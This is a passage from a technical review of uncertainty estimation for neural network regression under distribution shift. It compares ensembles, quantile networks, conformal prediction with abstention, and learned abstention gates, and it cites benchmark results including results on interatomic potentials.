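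ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, which may be one reason for the shortfall. The disagreement between ensemble members can then grow only in proportion to the distance from the data, while the error they share can grow with the square of that distance if the true curve bends. Yacht resistance, which rises steeply at high speeds, is a likely example.

The ensemble's intervals are generally wider where its errors are larger, so multiplying their widths by a suitable factor could restore much of the lost coverage. Lawal and colleagues did not test this. The factor would probably have to come from observations in the new conditions, because the ensemble already covered 96% of in-distribution observations and needed no widening there.

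The quantile network's point error was similar to the ensemble's, at 0.39 of the target's range, but its intervals were only two thirds as wide. The narrower intervals are consistent with the quantile network not allowing for model uncertainty. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of that allowance, because the ensemble also averages five networks and assumes normal noise.

Tree-based methods predict a constant beyond their last split, so the prediction and the interval stop changing. In the building energy data, heating demand rose with glazing, and the intervals from all the tree-based methods that never abstain covered between 2% and 4% of hard-shift cases. Calibrating these methods on held-out training data did not help, because their intervals were already in the right place on those data.

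### Abstaining instead of widening

Weighted conformal prediction is the only method in the benchmark that can abstain. It modifies conformalised quantile regression by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the test inputs. The correct weight is the density of test inputs divided by the density of training inputs, which the method estimates with a classifier trained to distinguish test inputs from training inputs.

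The new case also receives a weight. If this exceeds 5% of the total, no finite interval can meet a 95% target, so the interval becomes infinite and the method abstains. When all weights are equal, this gives the usual minimum of 19 calibration cases. With unequal weights, the effective number of cases is

(Σwⱼ)² / Σwⱼ²,

which is smaller than the actual number. Under soft shift, it fell to 12 on building energy and 7 on yachts, and the method abstained on 54% and 76% of test cases respectively.

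Under hard shift, it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. Lawal and colleagues consider this appropriate when the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions. Its remaining answers were not always reliable, and on the concrete dataset it answered only about eight cases per seed and covered 67% of them.

Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced the abstentions. On six datasets where the correct weights under soft shift are known, using them raised the abstention rate from 26% to 28%. Weights based on inputs also cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target. On the air quality data, the method still covered 95% of the cases it answered, but this coverage was not guaranteed.

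Held-out data can also be less independent than they seem. The turbofan data contain many measurements from each engine, so when Lawal and colleagues chose calibration cases by row, the calibration set included engines from the training set. Split conformal prediction then covered 90% of cases from new engines, compared with 96% when they chose calibration cases by engine, and its intervals were about a quarter narrower. Even without a change in operating conditions, the calibration errors understated how much each new engine differed from the training engines.

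### Wide intervals are not where the misses are

A network can abstain by rejecting any case with a wide interval. In November 2026, *Selective Prediction Intervals* compared this simpler rule with SelPI, a trained alternative that uses two network outputs, called gates, to determine when to abstain. Training lowers one gate where the interval is likely to miss the true value and the other where the point prediction is likely to be poor. The network gives a prediction only if both gates exceed thresholds set on validation data.

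The study used AUROC to measure how well interval width identifies failures. For misses, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen missed observation has a wider interval than a randomly chosen captured one. A value of 0.5 means width identifies misses no better than chance. The table gives medians over 18 tabular datasets. A point error counts as large if it is above the median among captured observations.

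| Signal | AUROC for misses | AUROC for large point errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Gate trained on interval loss | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Disagreement of five networks' predictions | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement of five networks' bounds | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Interval width predicts large point errors partly because the point prediction always lies between the bounds, so the error on an observation inside the interval cannot exceed the interval's width. The relation is reversed for observations outside the interval, which are more common when the interval is narrow.

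When the network kept only the narrowest 70% or so of intervals, a median of 11.3% of observations fell outside their intervals. Using the gates instead reduced this to 5.4%, with intervals 9.3% wider.

Theory predicts the opposite for coverage-width losses such as SelPI's, because the intervals that minimize them miss more often at noisy inputs, where the intervals are wide. In the running example, using width to predict misses would give an AUROC of about 0.79 with the minimum-width intervals derived earlier and 0.5 with the ideal intervals. The median AUROC of 0.38 means that something else outweighed this effect on most of the datasets.

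Finite data are one possible reason that intervals miss new observations. Suppose a flexible network learns bounds that just enclose the n training observations near some input. The next observation there falls outside them with probability 2/(n + 1), or 18% for n = 10, whatever the noise level. If the training observations happen to lie close together, the interval is narrow and misses more often. For example, if the noise is uniform over a range of 1, an interval within that range covers 70% of new observations if it is 0.7 wide and 90% if it is 0.9 wide.

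Errors in the fitted curve are another possible cause, and they matter most where noise is low. In the running example, if the bounds have the ideal width but the curve again has a standard error of 0.05, coverage is still 95% at x = 2 but falls to 83% at x = 0.5 and 24% at x = 0.2. Misses are therefore most common where the intervals are narrowest, even though the network has estimated the noise perfectly.

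The ensemble results fit this explanation. Disagreement among the five networks predicted misses well on Naval and Yacht, where noise is low, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.96. On power plant output, where noise dominates, the AUROCs were slightly below 0.5.

SelPI's training may also contribute. Its loss gives less weight to cases that the gates are likely to reject, so the penalty is small when a narrow interval misses such a case. If the measured widths come from networks trained this way, networks trained with the plain IPIV loss might show a weaker pattern.

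Dataset size does not show which cause matters most. On 581,835 taxi trips, the narrowest 70% or so of intervals covered only 88.7% of observations, while a similar share chosen by the gates covered 95.8%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain that gap. On an air pollution dataset that was also large, with 394,299 measurements, the corresponding figures were 93.5% and 94.3%.

These findings do not disprove the mathematical result, which assumes unlimited data. The result also concerns the true noise, whereas the findings are based on cases sorted by predicted width. If a network underestimates the width at a noisy input, the resulting miss is counted among those for narrow intervals.

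The gates also responded more strongly to unusual inputs. For each dataset, *Selective Prediction Intervals* examined the top fifth of values of the input variable most closely related to the errors. The gates' abstention rate rose there by a median of 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for the width rule and 13 to 17 for ensemble disagreement. The paper used the test errors to choose the variable, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new conditions. A gate is also an output of the network, so its value far from the training data is as unconstrained as the bounds are.

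### Ensembles and single networks on unfamiliar atomic structures

Chemists use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The quantum-mechanical calculations that supply the training data have almost no random noise, so nearly all the error comes from the model. These potentials are therefore a useful test of whether a method can detect model uncertainty.

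Disagreement within an ensemble can be a weak guide to its error even when test molecules resemble the training data. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared an ensemble of four networks with a small classifier that uses the internal features of a single network. On 3.76 million held-out molecules, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.23. The classifier sorted predictions into reliable and unreliable with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for the ensemble.

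A method that always answered "reliable" would have scored 60%. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on known errors for this task, while the ensemble used a simple cut-off at its median disagreement.

A larger ensemble does not make uncertainty estimates reliable where training data are thin or absent. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 models, on carbon structures and tested them on perfect crystals stretched and compressed by up to 10%. For graphene and graphite, the true energies lay within one standard deviation of the ensemble mean near the normal atomic spacing. Farther from that spacing, the errors often grew faster than the ensemble's spread.

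For diamond, most true energies lay outside that band, and in some cases the spread shrank as the error grew. The training data included 759 diamond structures, but the perfect crystals had little overlap with them. The members' disagreement may have stopped growing partly because the networks used tanh units, whose outputs level off.

Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tested three methods that add uncertainty estimates to an existing potential. The first trains a small network to predict a mean and a variance from the potential's internal features. The second trains several small output networks together on the same features and measures how much they disagree. The third uses the distance from a structure to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

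On familiar materials in the simplest setting, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.63 for the variance network, 0.64 for the small ensemble, and 0.26 for the distance method. Schmid and colleagues then applied all three to molecules on surfaces, using seven datasets unlike the training data. Correlations were negative on some datasets and as high as 0.76 on others. The variance network and the small ensemble each had negative correlations on four of the seven datasets with the smaller of two training sets and the potential trained on it, but on only one with the larger training set and a potential trained on it.

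The models ranked predictions by uncertainty more reliably than they estimated the size of that uncertainty. Schmid and colleagues measured the area between observed and ideal coverage over all target levels, which is 0 for perfect coverage and at most 0.5. This area was about 0.01 for the variance network and the small ensemble on familiar materials in the simplest setting, but averaged more than 0.35 for some models on the new datasets. Further training on examples from the most difficult new datasets gave positive correlations for every method.
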